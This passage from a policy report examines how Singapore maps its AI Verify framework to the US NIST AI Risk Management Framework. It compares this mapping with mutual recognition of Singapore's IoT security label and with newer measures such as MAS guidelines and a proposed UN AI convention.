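5. If nothing matches, go back to the NIST subcategory or ISO control and look for evidence directly.
6. Save a copy of the edition used, and give its date and format (PDF, spreadsheet or web page) in the cover note to the client.

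This takes perhaps 15 minutes for the lender's row and roughly a day for the whole 2023 table. Every company that uses the table currently has to repeat this work, but IMDA could do it once for all of them.

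## When a smaller country should map, and what Singapore has gained

A small country that depends on trade can't expect larger ones to adapt to its AI rules, so it has to decide how closely to follow theirs. It has roughly five options, which it can combine. The entries below are rough judgments and will vary by country and industry.

| Option | Cost to the country | What its companies gain | Control the country keeps |
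|---|---|---|---|
| Write its own binding law | High: drafting, a regulator and enforcement | Clear duties at home, but a second set of rules abroad | Full, though foreign companies may avoid a small market with unusual rules |
| Copy a larger country's law | Less drafting, but the same enforcement | Similar duties in both markets | Little: it has to follow each amendment or drift apart |
| Map a voluntary framework to others | Low: officials' time, then upkeep | Less time comparing frameworks, and some reuse of evidence | Nearly full |
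| Seek mutual recognition | Fairly high: a scheme with a definite result, a willing partner and negotiations | No second full assessment | Partial, because changes to the scheme can endanger the agreement |
| Help write international standards | Moderate, but over several years | One standard for many markets, if those markets adopt it | A say in the text and a free choice about adopting it |

A country that adopted the EU's AI Act word for word would give its companies familiar duties, but the EU wouldn't have to accept that country's assessments. A country's own rules can be expensive for companies even when they are fairly light. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, described the 2025 draft of AI guidelines for Singapore's financial sector as "generally less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act", but still expected "major compliance uplift exercises". These costs add up if many countries write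 their own rules. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has warned of "a patchwork of incompatible rules", as quoted in GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*.

Mapping makes most sense when both frameworks are voluntary and similar in purpose, and customers rather than regulators are asking the questions. Singapore was in that position with the United States in 2023. Where a foreign law can keep a product off the market, a country should consider seeking recognition or a shared standard, though either takes more resources than mapping.

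### What recognition adds: the cybersecurity label

Singapore has tried mutual recognition in a related field, the security of consumer devices. Its Cyber Security Agency (CSA) labels internet-connected devices, such as cameras and door locks, at four levels of security. Home routers must carry the label, and the government plans to raise the minimum for routers to Level 2 by 2027, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore to mandate higher cybersecurity standards for residential routers by 2027* (2026).

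Four countries currently recognise the label in some form. CSA's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* (internet of things, or connected devices) sets out the terms.

| Partner | What the partner does with Singapore's label | What Singapore does in return |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Accepts Level 2 and above as meeting its own label's requirements | Accepts the German label as Level 2 |
| South Korea | Accepts Level 3 and above as its Basic level | Accepts the Basic level and above as Level 3 |
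| United Kingdom | Treats any level as compliance with its product security law | Offers a simplified application for Level 1 |
| Japan | Offers a simplified application for its STAR-1 label, with extra evidence | Offers a simplified application for Level 1, with extra evidence |

The British arrangement has the most legal force. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to CSA's *Singapore Signs MoU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition*. The British regulations, reproduced by the legal database vLex, name Singapore's scheme and specify version 1.4 of April 2025. A manufacturer can therefore rely on the Singapore label to meet a British legal duty, which no AI crosswalk allows. Specifying the version also prevents the confusion that renumbering caused in AI Verify, although Singapore may need Britain to amend its regulations when the scheme changes.

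The Japanese arrangement is a useful model for people who write crosswalks, because it contains one. CSA acknowledges that the two schemes "are not directly equivalent" and lists the gaps. A product with Singapore's label needs extra evidence on nine Japanese requirements, while a product with the Japanese label needs it on only one Singapore provision, plus five more if it is a home gateway. Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which runs the Japanese scheme, can waive the checklist items that Singapore's label already covers, according to its *Regarding Mutual Recognition Application for Singapore CLS & JC-STAR*. So the manufacturer gets a list of what is missing and a promise to accept the rest, neither of which the 2023 AI table provides.

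These agreements had a good technical starting point. More and more countries use the European standard EN 303 645 for consumer devices, according to the UK government's *UK setting global benchmark on cyber standards boosting growth and protecting consumers*. The label also gives a foreign authority a definite result to accept, whereas AI Verify has no pass mark.

Recognition can end abruptly, however. Finland became Singapore's first partner in 2021, but the arrangement ended on 1 August 2025 because the Finnish agency Traficom closed its labelling scheme. Traficom announced that binding EU security requirements for wireless devices would apply from the same day. The timing suggests that EU law had made the voluntary label less useful, although CSA gives no reason for the closure. A small country can therefore lose an agreement because of a decision by an authority above its partner, such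 as the EU.

CSA also claims in *Singapore Signs Mutual Recognition Arrangements with Republic of Korea and Germany* (2024) that recognition reduces testing costs and time. This is easier to believe of recognition than of a crosswalk, because recognition lets a manufacturer skip an assessment, not just the work of comparing two documents.

### The case for mapping and three objections

Mapping is still attractive because it commits a government to so little. Singapore could withdraw the 2023 table without repealing a law or leaving a treaty. It could also map AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001 without weakening its ties to NIST. A country that copies one partner's law has more trouble aligning with a second partner whose law conflicts with the first.

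Mapping may also help a small country be heard in standards talks, because its officials have to learn the other side's text in detail and meet the people who write it. Singapore is now heard in those talks, and in April 2026 it hosted the international subcommittee on AI standards, a meeting that Enterprise Singapore expected to draw more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts. But Singapore had been active on AI governance for years, so the crosswalk can't be much of the reason.

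**A mapping removes no legal duty.** This objection is strongest in the EU. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request, and the presumption applies once the EU's Official Journal lists it. Neither AI Verify nor the AI RMF is such a standard, and a table linking them doesn't change that. The Act generally classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, so a Singapore lender that wanted to use its model in the EU would have to comply with the Act itself, and its AI Verify file would help only as evidence.

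The answer is less clear in the United States, because some state law gives weight to NIST's work. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, gives a company a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest Generative AI Profile. Singapore's 2025 crosswalk maps AI Verify to that Profile, so it could help a company organise its evidence. The company would still have to show compliance with the Profile itself, and the gaps between process and evidence in the table would matter. The act also allows "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework". AI Verify might qualify directly, in which case the company wouldn't need the crosswalk, but a Texas court would have to decide that.

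State laws may not be a stable basis for this either. In March 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for a national AI standard that would override some of them, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. On the whole the objection holds, because a crosswalk can help a company prove only what a law already allows it to prove.

**The larger partner can change its text alone.** NIST is already revising the AI RMF. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, according to *White House unveils AI Action Plan* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. NIST listed the revision among its tasks in the March slides *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). In August, the online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) still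 had a notice that a revision was in progress.

Govern 3, on workforce diversity and inclusion, is the row of the 2023 table most vulnerable to revision. NIST could delete the category, rewrite it or keep only part of it. Govern 3.2, on people's roles in overseeing AI, doesn't depend on the diversity language and might survive, perhaps under another number. If NIST reuses the old number for something else, readers of the 2023 table will have the same trouble they now have with AI Verify's numbers. The 2025 table could be affected too, because the Profile numbers its actions by AI RMF subcategory.

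Singapore doesn't have to follow NIST, though, which is an advantage of mapping the AI RMF rather than copying it. If Singapore had put the framework into its own law, it would now have to either amend that law or diverge from the United States. Under the mapping, a company can keep its cross-departmental governance committee, which the crosswalk lists beside Govern 3, because AI Verify still calls for one. IMDA only has to revise the crosswalk table, but its record on that is poor. It still hasn't corrected the 2023 table to reflect its own changes to AI Verify.

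Until NIST publishes the new text, a company should give the framework's version number ("AI RMF 1.0") in its cover note and keep its Govern 3 evidence.

Identical answers to a process check may hide differences in what companies actually do. Two companies can both answer "yes" when one has tested its model thoroughly and the other has barely tested it. An American customer using the crosswalk then sees the same NIST category beside both answers. More detailed rows wouldn't solve this, and the whistleblower row in the 2025 table has the same weakness.

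The device labels suggest a better remedy. South Korea accepts Singapore's label only from Level 3, probably because its own scheme requires laboratory testing at every level. An AI crosswalk could set a similar threshold by marking which entries need only a document and which need a test result. It would then need an agreed testing method, which Singapore has started working on separately.

### What the evidence shows so far

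Singapore has produced documents, and its second NIST table is far more detailed than the first, but it is much harder to establish whether companies use them.

Companies had been able to use the 2023 table for 19 months when IMDA released the 2025 one. The announcement on the AI Verify Foundation's news page names no company that had used the earlier table and gives no measured saving. It repeats a promise from Josephine Teo, the minister, that the mapping "will make it easier" for businesses to meet their AI safety obligations in both countries.

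In the foundation's Global AI Assurance Pilot, companies that used generative AI worked with specialist testing firms between March and May 2025. More than 100 people from over 30 organisations took part. The turnout is decent evidence of interest in testing, but it doesn't show that anyone used a crosswalk.

Any time saved by the crosswalk is probably modest, because the table shortens only the search for relevant documents. A company that gets the same questions from many American clients would save more, because it could reuse its answers. IMDA could measure the saving with a fairly inexpensive trial in which a few companies answer the same client questionnaire with and without the table, record their hours, and have an American reviewer judge the quality of the answers.

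Legal acceptance is a separate matter again, and nothing in the crosswalk matches the British regulations on device labels.

The diplomatic results are also hard to judge. The foundation's 2025 announcement doesn't mention the bilateral AI Governance Group that the two governments had planned in 2023. But the second crosswalk does show that the working relationship outlasted the first one and continued through a change of administration in Washington. That is a gain for a small country, though it's hard to measure.

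### What Singapore has added by 2026

Singapore has since moved towards the more demanding options. Its proposed testing standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, covers benchmarking (running systems on a common set of tasks) and red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults). The standard is meant to make test results reproducible and comparable. If it succeeds, an American client could compare a Singapore company's results with those of another supplier, which AI Verify's yes-or-no answers don't allow. But the standard was only a proposal in April 2026, and countries will still be free to ignore it.

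Enterprise Singapore writes that the proposal builds on the AI Verify toolkit and on Singapore's later work on testing generative AI, but doesn't mention the crosswalks. So the toolkit's tests, which the officials left out of the 2023 table, are now part of the basis for a possible international standard.

Singapore has also begun to assess the organisations that issue AI certificates and test reports. Since 17 February 2025 its national accreditation body has assessed organisations that want to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, according to the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*. The AI Verify Foundation runs a separate programme for firms that test AI systems. It examines their technical competence, finances and standing, and has accredited a first group. Both programmes give a foreign client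 some reason to trust the people behind a certificate or test report, which a crosswalk cannot do because it only points the client to the document.

In finance, Singapore has gone further than voluntary frameworks. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The guidelines are supervisory expectations rather than a statute, but a bank can hardly treat them as optional. According to Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, Sections 3 and 4 cover oversight and risk management systems, and Sections 5 and 6 cover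 controls over the AI life cycle and the institution's capabilities.

These guidelines make mapping more useful. They make financial institutions accountable for managing the risks of third-party AI, so a regulated lender that bought its credit model would have to answer to MAS on much of the same subject its American client raised about Manage 3. A table linking the MAS guidelines to AI Verify and the AI RMF would let the lender prepare one file for both MAS and the client. The draft guidelines also included a simpler form of interoperability by letting branches and subsidiaries of foreign groups use their parent's AI risk framework, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*. Under such a rule, the Singapore branch of an American bank could start from its head office's work without going through AI Verify.

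Singapore's most ambitious step so far has been diplomatic. On 26 September 2026, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that countries should explore a framework convention on AI safeguards. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports that Balakrishnan also called for rigorous testing before deployment and suggested that an international institution might set common technical standards, as the International Telecommunication Union does for telecoms. That week, Singapore joined more than 20 other countries and the EU in a declaration calling for binding international oversight of the most advanced models.

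Common rules of this kind would make some bilateral crosswalks unnecessary, but they are a long way off, and Singapore isn't waiting for them. Two days before the UN speech, Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state for digital development and information, argued that countries with different regulations could still find common ground on evaluation and incident reporting (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). In October Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested that interested countries start with a pilot for reporting AI incidents, and recommended a "practical and flexible approach" (CNA, 2026, *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*). Such a pilot would also need some mapping, because countries would have to work out which of their incident categories correspond before they could compare reports.
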